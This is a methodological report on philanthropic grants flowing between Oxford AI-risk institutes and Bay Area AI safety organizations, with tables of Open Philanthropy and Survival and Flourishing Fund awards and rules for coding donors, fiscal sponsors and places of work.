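# Philanthropic funding flows between Oxford institutes and Bay Area AI risk organizations

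## The funders, the Oxford institutes and the Bay Area organizations

AI risk is the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence will cause catastrophic harm, because people misuse it or lose control of it. Since about 2015, a handful of donors have funded much of the research on it. A good deal of that research has taken place in Oxford, where philosophers began writing about AI risk in the 2000s, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several leading AI companies have offices and a cluster of nonprofits grew up around Berkeley.

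The donor Jaan Tallinn recalled in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) that when he first took an interest in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at one Oxford institute. He found his collaborators there and went on to give much of his money there.

Because these donors publish much of their giving, outsiders can ask how much money moved between Oxford and the Bay Area, and in which direction. They can also ask whether the few people who fund the work in both places control it. The answer to one question does not settle the other, since two charities can depend on the same donor without exchanging any money, and a donor can provide most of a charity's funding without controlling how it is run.

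### The funders

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, has given the most. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that advisers often told Tuna to give to causes she felt connected to, but she thought that if every major donor did so, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest opportunities to help. That concern led to Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

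Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so older records list its grants under the earlier name. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) dated the start of its AI safety funding to 2015 and put its grants on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion. That total also includes grants for malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing policy, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. A grant under the new name may contain no money from Moskovitz or Tuna, because Coefficient Giving also directs funds from donors other than Good Ventures. It directed more than $100 million from these donors in 2024 and had more than doubled that figure by November 2025.

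Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends, but GiveWell's field is global health, so the commitment shows only that the funder is still active. A different fund's records include a set of 2026 grants with Moskovitz's name on them, which are better evidence of continued giving for AI risk.

That fund developed around Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who lives in Estonia. He helped build the internet-calling service Skype, sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005, and invested in start-ups. He also held cryptocurrency and donated some of it. Fortune (2020) found that he had given 350 ether and 50 bitcoins to Faculty AI, a London company, worth about $750,000 in total at the time. He based his charitable target on the price of ether. For 2024 he had pledged 20,000 times the coin's lowest price that year, or $42 million, and his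 donations funded $51 million in grants. That completed a five-year pledge, and by early 2025 he had made over $4 million in new grants.

Tallinn, who funds research into the dangers of AI, owes much of his present wealth to a company that builds it. He was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), that stake has made him a billionaire.

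Tallinn began giving before Open Philanthropy did. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell staff talked with Tallinn in 2011, four years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety.

Much of Tallinn's money now goes out through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is closer to a selection process than to a foundation with an endowment. It collects applications, and outside assessors advise donors on whom to fund. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve assessors. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from a Berkeley charity, which had received the money from Tallinn. It also has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a larger charity that holds the money while SFF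 recommends gifts from it. Money from Tallinn, who is Estonian, can therefore be in California before anyone has picked a recipient.

Other donors, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, have joined Tallinn in SFF's rounds. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding many of the grants, and the main round grew to $63.64 million, compared with an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz's involvement means that SFF's and Open Philanthropy's grant lists for 2026 can't safely be treated as records of different people's money, as their earlier lists could.

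Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 with the fortune they appeared to have made from the exchange. The fund ended that November, when FTX went bankrupt.

### Oxford

This report uses "Oxford institutes" only for recipients that are research bodies inside the University of Oxford. The university employs their staff, holds their money and can close them. The report counts charities and spin-outs with Oxford addresses, Oxford founders or both separately, as "Oxford-linked organizations", because gifts to them do not go to the university.

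Tallinn had in mind the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study what he called big-picture questions, including human extinction. Its first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million that year. A small part of that gift paid for a few researchers for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Elon Musk donated later, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. By FHI's last years, its biggest donor was Open Philanthropy. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history, discloses that Open Philanthropy funds it too. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after a long conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy.

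The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people can do the most good. AI was one of several subjects in its publications, which also covered population ethics, social discounting and animal welfare. The Future of Humanity Institute listed AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, among the fields it helped to start, but its staff also wrote about human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. Counting all funding for either institute as AI risk funding would therefore overstate the total.

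The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the only one still open. It studies how governments and companies should regulate and manage AI. It is part of the university's Oxford Martin School, which was founded by the same James Martin and is named after him.

Outside the university, the best-known body is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It runs conferences and online forums for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Until 2022, the legal charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism housed many projects, including the team that ran the conferences. The charity then renamed itself Effective Ventures, and the team kept the old name. A payment to "the Centre for Effective Altruism" in 2021 may therefore have been for another of the charity's projects, such as the careers adviser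 80,000 Hours.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and became an independent AI policy research organization in 2021. Forethought is a small Oxford group that studies how society could get through a rapid transition to very advanced AI. The Oxford China Policy Lab works on technology and US-China relations. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit that continues some of FHI's research.

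### The Bay Area

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the Bay Area organizations, predates FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to build a friendly AI, but later decided that preventing an unfriendly one was more urgent. For most of its existence, it did mathematical research in Berkeley toward that goal.

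Two nearby organizations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Lightcone Infrastructure, came out of the same circle. CFAR teaches workshops on clear thinking. Lightcone, which was a CFAR project for some years, raises money on the funding site Manifund for the discussion forum LessWrong, the more technical AI Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or CHAI, in 2016 as a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It is the only Californian organization in this report that is part of a university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, or BERI, is an independent charity despite its name. It helps university research groups by hiring people and buying things for them, and it passed on the money from Tallinn that started SFF.

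Andrew Critch's career shows how closely these organizations are related. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), he co-founded CFAR, held a research fellowship at MIRI, worked full-time at CHAI, co-founded BERI, and set up SFF with Tallinn's support. Such ties matter to the question of control because people can have influence through their roles as well as through funding.

The remaining five are younger and mostly technical. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, designs safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system is working against its operators. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical work on alignment. It also had a team that tested whether AI models could carry out dangerous tasks, and in the first half of 2023 SFF recommended $3,247,000 for that team, the largest grant of the round. The team became a separate organization later that year and is now called METR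 (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). FAR AI does alignment research and organizes events for the field. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with public advocacy. In 2023 it issued a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI scientists, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, handles political work. In SFF's 2025 round, the Action Fund received $772,000 and the Center received $289,000.

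### Grant records and their vocabulary

A grant record is a funder's public entry for one award, giving the recipient, amount, approximate date and purpose. It is the funder's own statement, not a bank record of the payment. SFF keeps its records in a six-column table. Four of its entries appear below, with the organizations' names shortened.

| Round | Source | Organization | Amount | Receiving charity | Purpose |
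|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Tallinn & Moskovitz | Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 + $206,000‡ and $1,246,000 | BERI | General support of the Lab |
| 2025 | Tallinn | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | The university's Development Trust Fund | General support of the Initiative |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $170,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure | General support of the Initiative |
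| 2024 | Tallinn | METR | $204,000 | METR | General support |

The top row lists the amounts in the same order as the donors. Tallinn gives the Oxford China Policy Lab $149,000 outright, and Moskovitz gives $1,246,000. The double dagger marks a matching pledge, here $206,000, which the Lab gets only if it raises money elsewhere.

General support, the phrase in the last column, means that the recipient may spend the grant on any of its work. Other grants are for a single project. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $42,807 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for a multi-week cybersecurity bootcamp, and the Initiative could not properly have spent that money on rent. General support gives the donor less control, at least on paper, because the recipient chooses the work. But the donor can still give nothing the next year, and a director who depends on one donor is unlikely to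 forget that.

In two of the four rows, one charity receives the money and a different organization, on another continent, does the work. BERI acts here as a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Lightcone did the same for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024. A year later, SFF recommended another $60,000 for Bostrom's group, this time with the group's own company as the receiving charity. Even if the research stayed the same, a count by receiving charity would place the earlier grant in Berkeley and the later one with an Oxford-linked organization.

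The organization receiving grants on GovAI's behalf has changed even more often. SFF recommended money for GovAI through BERI in early 2021, through CEA later that year, through Effective Ventures in 2023, and through GovAI's own American charity in 2025.

Convenience explains some of these routes, even for institutes that could take money directly. FHI's staff invented a unit of labour, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which Ough reports is how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account.

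In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary, and someone other than the donor chooses who receives it. An early example in this field was Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* lists the gift as money for regranting. Manifund regrants on a smaller scale. Each year it gives a number of AI safety experts budgets of $100,000 or more each, which they mostly use to make quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to young projects. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 such regrantors have made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million. One of the larger grants, $200,000 in February 2026, went to Forethought in Oxford. A regrantor chose Forethought as the recipient, whereas a fiscal sponsor would have passed on money that a donor had already meant for it.

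## Deciding what counts as money crossing the Atlantic

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Tallinn gave $311,000 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $289,000 to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Neither grant was a payment between the two organizations, so the direct flow, meaning money that an Oxford body pays to a Bay Area body or the reverse, was zero. But Tallinn lives in Estonia, so the $289,000 was transatlantic giving, in which a donor's money goes to a recipient across the ocean. The full $600,000 was common-donor funding, which a third party gives separately to bodies in both places.

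The same dollar can appear in two of these amounts, as Tallinn's $289,000 does, so adding them together would count some money twice. Transatlantic giving is the better guide to whether Oxford's research relies on Californian wealth, while common-donor funding better shows whether the two communities depend on the same people.

### Where the money starts

The donor's location determines whether a grant crosses the Atlantic, and in which direction. If Jaan Tallinn is treated as a donor in Estonia, his grants to Berkeley cross westward, while his grants to Oxford don't cross at all. Good Ventures money starts in California, so only its grants to Oxford cross, and they go eastward. Getting Tallinn's location wrong would seriously distort the totals, because he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects worldwide through SFF, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer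 Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

Aitem of funding can be traced from the donor's home or from the account that the money leaves. For the first half of 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists three sources of support for the forum LessWrong: $290,000 from SFF's own donor-advised fund, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb. The donor-advised fund and LessWrong are both in California, so a count by account would treat the $290,000 as a local gift. A count by original donor would depend on whose money went into the fund. SFF's starting money came from Tallinn, which suggests that the $290,000 also crossed the ocean, at an earlier stage.

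Classifying donors by where they made their fortunes also has some merit, but nobody could apply the rule consistently because grant records don't show which asset funded which grant. The rule would count even Tallinn's grants to Oxford as partly Californian, because he holds a stake in Anthropic, a San Francisco company.

This report classifies money by the donor's home or, for a donor-advised fund, by the home of whoever put the money in, where that is known. Tallinn's grants to Berkeley therefore count as a westward flow, although none of that money comes from Oxford. Subtracting them from Good Ventures' grants to Oxford would produce a "net flow" between two places that had exchanged no money, so the report keeps the two directions separate and names the donors included in each total.

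### One grant, coded three ways

Where the money ends up is just as debatable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant for the Oxford China Policy Lab has BERI in Berkeley as its receiving charity, so whether the grant counts as crossing the Atlantic depends on which two endpoints are used, even leaving Tallinn's matching pledge aside for now.

| Start and end of the count | Tallinn's $149,000 | Moskovitz's $1,246,000 | Amount crossing |
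|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's home to receiving charity | Estonia to Berkeley | Stays in California | $149,000 westward |
| Donor's home to place of work | Stays in Europe | California to Oxford | $1,246,000 eastward |
| Receiving charity to place of work | Berkeley to Oxford | Berkeley to Oxford | $1,395,000 eastward |

All three answers are correct. If every step is traced, Tallinn's money crosses the Atlantic twice, going from his home in Europe to Berkeley and then back to Oxford, where it pays for the work.

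There is a good case for classifying grants by the receiving charity, because the funder names it in the record and an outsider can look for the payment in its accounts. Classifying them by place of work takes more judgment. There is decent evidence that the Oxford China Policy Lab works in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) describes the Lab's members as researchers based at the University of Oxford, and the Lab calls itself a research hub "at Oxford". OxTalks, the university's events listing, lists the Lab as organizing seminars in the university's Manor Road Building in 2024. None of this proves that every member works in the city, and for groups whose staff work remotely the answer may be a guess.

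Even so, counting by place of work is better here. The Lab appears in SFF's list every year from 2022 to 2026, for a total of $2,357,000 excluding matching pledges, and BERI is the receiving charity each time. Counting by receiving charity would credit all of that money to Berkeley and none to Oxford, which would poorly describe who is paying for what.

This report counts money as flowing from where the donor lives to where the work is done. BERI, a fiscal sponsor in this case, has its own column. Its payments to the Lab don't count as direct flow from Berkeley to Oxford, because BERI didn't choose the Lab and the same dollars already appear under Tallinn and Moskovitz.

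### Institutes, charities and people who move

The Lab uses university rooms, but the university doesn't receive its grants, so the Lab is an Oxford-linked organization rather than an Oxford institute. Leaving such organizations out would make the list cleaner and would suit a study of the university's own dependence on donors.

Counting only institutes would also produce some strange results, as with GovAI. In the first half of 2021, SFF listed the group as part of FHI, with $253,000 from Tallinn and $17,000 from McCaleb. In the second half it listed GovAI without FHI, with $591,000 from Tallinn. An institutes-only count would leave out the second amount, even though SFF's support for GovAI had more than doubled. Both kinds of recipient therefore stay in the count, each classified by its status when the funder made the award.

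A grant should be classified by where the researcher worked when it was made. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford £323,646, then worth about $430,000, for research on the global politics of AI led by Allan Dafoe at FHI. It had already funded this work in 2017, when Dafoe was at Yale. A history of the research would include both grants, but the Yale money went to Connecticut, so it doesn't count as transatlantic funding even though Dafoe later moved to Oxford.

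### AI risk or all work

The Dafoe grant also illustrates a hazard of searching by recipient. It appears under "University of Oxford", with no mention of FHI in its title, alongside grants that have nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy listed twelve grants under that name:

| Focus area | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Potential risks from advanced AI | 4 | $6,739,621 |
| Global health R&D (all for malaria) | 3 | $9,299,915 |
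| Global catastrophic risks capacity building | 1 | $776,271 |
| Scientific research, biosecurity and farm animal welfare | 4 | $1,461,336 |

The twelve grants total $18.3 million, but only 37% of that is for AI research, less than the share for malaria research. The largest malaria grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford — Malaria Vaccine Manufacturing*, pays for making blood-stage vaccines so that researchers can test them in combination with R21, an existing vaccine. Professor Simon Draper leads the project.

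Draper's team and the AI Governance Initiative belong to the same university, which might hesitate to upset a donor who pays for both. That would be a reason to mention the malaria money when discussing the donor's influence, but not to include it in a total for AI risk.

Filtering by focus area removes the malaria grants but introduces a smaller error by also excluding some AI safety funding. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's access to a shared office but filed the grant under capacity building, so the filter would exclude it.

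Some awards can't be cleanly classified by any filter. Open Philanthropy's largest package for FHI covered AI, biosecurity and what the institute called macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-term prospects. The Oxford China Policy Lab is also hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute says the Lab pays particular attention to risks from AI, but the Lab's own short description covers only US-China competition, and one of its 2024 seminars was about China's nuclear weapons. SFF doesn't assign focus areas that might settle the question.

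We count the whole of any award that covers both AI and other work, and label it "mixed" so that a skeptical reader can subtract it. Splitting these awards would be less honest, because an outsider would have to invent the percentages. We count grants without the label if the funder files them under AI, or if their recipient or stated purpose is plainly about AI. We exclude plainly unrelated work, such as malaria vaccines.

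### Awards, payments and spending

An award is the amount a funder announces, a payment is the amount it transfers, and spending is the amount the recipient uses. Awards and payments can differ widely, as the FHI package shows. Open Philanthropy recommended "up to" £13,428,434 over three years and reported that it had committed $12,250,810 so far, with the rest depending on FHI's success in hiring. The gap is easy to miss because the figures are in different currencies. At about $1.33 to the pound, the rate in the Dafoe grant, the maximum was about $17.8 million, so Open Philanthropy had committed a little over two-thirds of it.

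Payments can also exceed awards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes some advance payments, called Speculation Grants, before its assessors have finished. In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, to which it had already awarded a Speculation Grant of $433,911. It recommended $60,000 for Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which had an advance of $80,000. When SFF announced the round, it had distributed only $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it recommended, and it warned that some grants might never be completed.

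The count uses awards, minus any part that still depends on a condition, because awards are the one amount that all the main funders publish. For the FHI package, the count includes $12,250,810. Payments would be the best measure of the money that moved, but they are much harder to find and can fall in a different year from the award. Tallinn, for example, mentions 2024 grants that were still being paid out in 2025. Spending is even harder to trace, and an institute that closes, as FHI did, may leave part of an award unspent.

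Matching pledges depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants propose how many dollars SFF's donors will add for each dollar raised. SFF's list doesn't give the Oxford China Policy Lab's rate. At one for one, the Lab would have to raise $206,000 to collect Tallinn's full pledge. At four for one it would need only $51,500, and at 0.25 for one, $824,000. Moskovitz's $1,246,000 doesn't count toward this, since SFF excludes donations that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the same round. A recipient that raises part of the money gets part of the match, if the match is at least $10,000 in a quarter.

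SFF describes the pledges as a strong intention but not a legal agreement. Leaving them out will understate some recipients' income, perhaps badly. Pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, and $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000. But including them would treat money that GovAI still had to earn as money it already had. This report therefore lists pledges in a separate column and adds them to the totals only when there is evidence of payment.

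### Years, currencies and changing records

Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a March 2025 grant of £4,251,555, or about $5,423,018, over four years. Entering it all under 2025 overstates funding for that year and understates it for the next three. Spreading it evenly gives about $1.36 million a year, which is closer to what the Initiative can spend, but assumes a payment schedule that isn't in the record. Both methods give the same total, so for totals the sheet enters the full amount in the year of the award. It also records the length of the grant, because an annual average is more useful for judging how much a recipient depends on a donor.

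Currency conversion makes little difference to the count. The Initiative's grant works out at $1.28 to the pound and Dafoe's at $1.33. Converting the Initiative's grant at Dafoe's rate would add about $220,000, or 4%, which is far less than the error from assigning a fiscal sponsor to the wrong place or counting a vaccine grant. Sterling amounts give a better idea of what an Oxford employer can afford, since it pays salaries in pounds. But most of the records are in dollars, so the count keeps the funder's own dollar figure and notes the sterling amount beside it.

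A few dollar figures are only estimates. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a five-year grant of £2,410,953. The stated value of $3,112,969 depended on future exchange rates because the conversion would take place with each annual instalment.

The totals are not adjusted for inflation, so that readers can check them against the grant pages. The US consumer price index rose by about a third between 2015 and 2024, so a dollar in the earliest grants bought noticeably more research than a recent one. Adjusted figures would be fairer for comparing early donors with late ones.

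Funders also revise their records. Open Philanthropy at one point listed a grant of £14,500, about $18,309, for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's office fees. After an update in September 2025, Good Ventures listed two grants totaling £23,575, about $30,520. Two careful people could disagree by two-thirds because they checked in different months, so each entry needs the date the record was read.

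These two funders publish overlapping databases, so the same grant can be counted twice. The malaria manufacturing grant also appears in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Malaria Vaccine Manufacturing*. The Future of Life Institute's $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab appears both on the institute's website and in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) list. Round totals can overlap too. SFF once announced $21.29 million that included $9.62 million recommended by a separate program, Lightspeed Grants. Adding up individual grants, each entered once, is safer than adding up announced totals.

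### The coding sheet

Each donor's share of each award has its own row in a spreadsheet. The table below lists the spreadsheet's columns, with the rule for each and the entry for Moskovitz's share of the 2026 Oxford China Policy Lab grant.

| Column | Rule | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Donor and home | Person or foundation whose money it is | Dustin Moskovitz, California |
| Year and length | Full sum in the award year | 2026; no length given |
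| Amount | Award in unadjusted dollars, without conditional parts | $1,246,000 |
| Sterling amount | Only if the funder gives one | None |
| Matching pledge | Outside the total until paid | None |
| Receiving charity | Recorded, but doesn't set the direction | BERI, Berkeley |
| Place of work | Location at the time of the award | Oxford China Policy Lab, Oxford |
| Type of recipient | Oxford institute, Oxford-linked or Bay Area | Oxford-linked |
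| AI risk | Yes, mixed or no; "no" stays out | Mixed |
| Transatlantic giving | Donor's home to place of work | Eastward |
| Direct flow | Only if one side pays the other from money it controls | No |
| Common-donor funding | Donor also funds the other place | Yes; $3,011,000 to Lightcone in the same round |
| Record | Source and date of reading | SFF's list, November 2026 |

The donor's name comes from the finished list because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the 2026 round named only Tallinn as its funder. Tallinn's share goes in a second row, with Estonia as his home, $149,000 as the amount and $206,000 in the pledge column. That row is marked as not crossing the Atlantic.

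## Reading Open Philanthropy's grant records

Open Philanthropy's database is the largest public record of this money, but filtering it by the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" leaves out most of the Oxford institutes' funding. The filter shows about $9 million for the Oxford institutes and $104 million for the main Bay Area organizations, while searching by recipient shows about $47 million and $117 million.

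The two searches give different results because Open Philanthropy put most of its Bay Area grants under AI but most of its Oxford grants under broader headings such as global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill a large share of humanity. Filtering for AI therefore makes Oxford look like a minor recipient, with less than a tenth of the Bay Area's funding, when it actually received about two-fifths as much as the Bay Area.

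### Where to search

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds now has its own database, so a search for an Oxford institute has to cover several databases. From 2012 to mid-2025, the funder also wrote a short page about most grants. These pages are more useful than the database rows because they often give the grant's length, its conditions and the charity that received the payment.

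Some old links no longer work. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* notes that the address of a 2019 grant page for MIRI now leads to a general page for one of Coefficient's funds. Longterm Wiki has copied more than 2,600 of the grants, which helps when a page has moved, but its copies need checking too. For example, a side table in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* lists Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue, as the recipient of two Lightcone grants.

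The safest approach is to search for each organization by name, then for its university, and then for any charity that might have received money on its behalf. The last step is slow, but it finds one of the larger Oxford grants.

### The Oxford institutes

Open Philanthropy lists eight awards under FHI's name, totaling $20,439,235, and six for the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), totaling $17,626,434. The table also includes the four AI grants that Open Philanthropy filed under the University of Oxford.

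| Recipient | Grant | Amount | Date and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $115,652 | 2016 |
| FHI | General support | $1,995,425 | 2017 |
| FHI | Work on global catastrophic risks | $12,250,810 | July 2018, three years |
| FHI | New doctoral positions | $939,263 | Between the 2018 and 2021 awards |
| FHI | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 | 2019 or 2020, two grants |
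| FHI | Research Scholars Programs | $3,121,861 | 2021, two years |
| FHI | Survey of economists | $30,000 | August 2021 |
| FHI | Administration and operations | $400,000 | 2021 |
| GPI | General support | $3,112,969 | February 2018, five years |
| GPI | General support | $3,298,715 | 2020 |
| GPI | General support | $3,333,997 | 2021, four years |
| GPI | General support | $2,296,001 | 2022 |
| GPI | General support | $2,506,291 | 2023 |
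| GPI | General support | $3,078,461 | October 2023 |
| University | Global politics of AI | $429,770 | Led by Allan Dafoe at FHI |
| University | Replication of research on language models | $622,167 | Filed under AI |
| University | AI cybersecurity project | $264,666 | Filed under AI |
| University | AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | March 2025, four years |

The 18 entries add up to $44,805,290, but that sum needs three corrections.

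First, adding Open Philanthropy's general support grant to FHI and its earlier biosecurity grant could count some money twice. On its page for the $1,995,425 general support grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the award "conceptually encompasses" the $115,652 biosecurity grant, which paid for FHI to hire the researcher Piers Millett. Good Ventures used the same phrase. It could mean that the larger amount includes the smaller one, or only that one page explains the reasons for two separate grants.

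The second reading is more likely. FHI planned to put £1 million of the £1,620,452 into its reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff, which leaves nothing for Millett's post. Open Philanthropy also described the two as separate grants on its later page about the 2018 award. The question hardly matters for a total of AI funding, because the smaller grant was for biosecurity and is excluded under either reading.

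The next correction adds a grant that a search for FHI misses. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million, about $1,835,390, for FHI's office, which several other organizations shared. The payment went to Effective Ventures, which the database lists as the recipient. Good Ventures' database entry, *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*, names the same recipient, so searching there for FHI wouldn't find the grant either.

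Open Philanthropy does not always file grants under the charity that received the payment. When it gave $400,000 for FHI's administration, it paid the money to Effective Ventures, as it did with the 2022 grant, but this time it filed the grant under FHI. The 2022 grant is counted here as FHI's because its stated purpose was FHI's office, with a note that other groups benefited. This raises FHI's total by 9%.

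The last correction moves $450,000 that Open Philanthropy gave GovAI in 2020. The database lists it under GovAI's own name, but GovAI was still part of FHI then. With all three corrections, the total for the Oxford institutes is $46,975,028.

Open Philanthropy filed $9,185,046 of this money under AI. That figure is too low an estimate of AI risk funding because it leaves out the 2018 award, which explicitly covered AI. The full $47 million is probably too high, because GPI worked on many other subjects. If a single estimate is needed, the best is $29.3 million, which excludes GPI but still includes FHI's other research.

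### Awards that change after the announcement

The 2018 award to FHI, part of which depended on hiring, is the largest on the Oxford side, and its amount is the least stable. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists five dates on which the funder revised the amount, the last in January 2021, but not the earlier amounts. Figures copied from the entry in 2018 and 2021 could therefore differ even if both were copied correctly.

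The revisions also distort the timing. The whole sum is still dated July 2018, so any money that Open Philanthropy added in 2020 appears to have been granted in 2018. GPI's first grant has the same problem, because when Open Philanthropy supplemented the February 2018 award in August 2019, it changed the original amount instead of adding an entry.

Grant amounts can also go down. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* originally listed $2,400,000 for projects mentored by the researcher Ethan Perez. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* has almost identical wording but lists $680,000, with a note that the funder updated it in September 2025. These are almost certainly the same award. The other $1,720,000 may never have been paid, or Open Philanthropy may have moved it to a different entry. The count uses the newer figure to avoid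 counting that money twice if it appears elsewhere.

### GovAI, Effective Ventures and Forethought

The Oxford-linked organizations need a separate list, partly because their largest grants have little to do with research at Oxford. The GovAI amounts come from Open Philanthropy and exclude the 2020 grant that now counts toward FHI.

| Organization | Grant | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Field building, 2021 | $2,537,600 |
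| GovAI | Workshop and research assistant | $69,732 |
| GovAI | General support, 2023 | $3,000,000 |
| GovAI | General support, 2024 | $2,500,000 |
| GovAI | General support, November 2024, two entries | $400,000 and $600,000 |
| GovAI | General support and field building, February 2025 | $2,995,207 and $441,613 |
| Effective Ventures | General support, December 2022 | $11,425,000 |
| Effective Ventures | AI Safety Communications Centre, August 2023 | $288,000 |
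| Effective Ventures | Oxford office space, 2023 and 2024 | About $320,000 and $500,000 |
| CEA and the university | New shared office in Oxford | $776,271 |
| CEA | General support, June and November 2023, through the American charity | $2,360,192 and $3,406,887 |
| CEA | General support, May 2024 | $23,153,562 |
| CEA | Groups team, two entries | $710,042 and $322,536 |
| CEA | Costs of leaving Effective Ventures, May 2024 | $460,000 |

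GovAI's entries total $12,544,152. Its two grants from November 2024 have the same title, so removing duplicates by title would wrongly delete either $400,000 or $600,000. Matching on both amount and title is safer, but it is still worth opening both grant pages to check.

GovAI also received money before it had its own entries. Parts of FHI's 2017 and 2018 grants went to GovAI when it was still FHI's Governance of AI program. A history of GovAI would include these amounts, but this report counts them toward FHI.

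CEA's grants are harder to find because Open Philanthropy filed them under three names. The $23,153,562 is under the Centre for Effective Altruism, the cost of CEA's departure from Effective Ventures is under the Effective Ventures Foundation, and the June 2023 grant is under that foundation's American counterpart. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* reports that the November 2023 grant had a companion grant to the British charity, so finding one grant is a reason to look for a second.

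Including or excluding CEA changes Oxford's total far more than any filing error does. The May 2024 grant alone is larger than everything Open Philanthropy gave under FHI's name. But CEA serves a worldwide movement, and AI is only one of that movement's causes. Some grants to CEA paid for work in Massachusetts, including $8,875,000 in August 2022 for a shared workspace in Harvard Square. The count therefore lists CEA and the general grants to Effective Ventures separately and excludes them from Oxford's main total. A study of how the effective altruism movement was funded would include them.

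The AI Safety Communications Centre clearly belongs in an AI count, because Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre* describes it as a project that helped AI safety researchers deal with the press. The two office grants are less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2023* and *Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2024* both refer to space in Oxford but don't name the occupants, so both grants are labeled "mixed".

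Forethought has no separate amount in the table, but it is mentioned in the $776,271 entry. Open Philanthropy filed that entry under the University of Oxford, although it combines two grants, one to the university and one to CEA. The money was for a new office that CEA would share with FHI, GPI and the Forethought Foundation, a predecessor of today's Forethought. Outsiders can't tell how much each of the four benefited, so assigning Forethought an equal share of $194,068 would be arbitrary.

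### The Bay Area organizations

The Bay Area table combines smaller grants made in the same year. It covers only work in the Bay Area, so it leaves out money that a Berkeley charity received for a project elsewhere.

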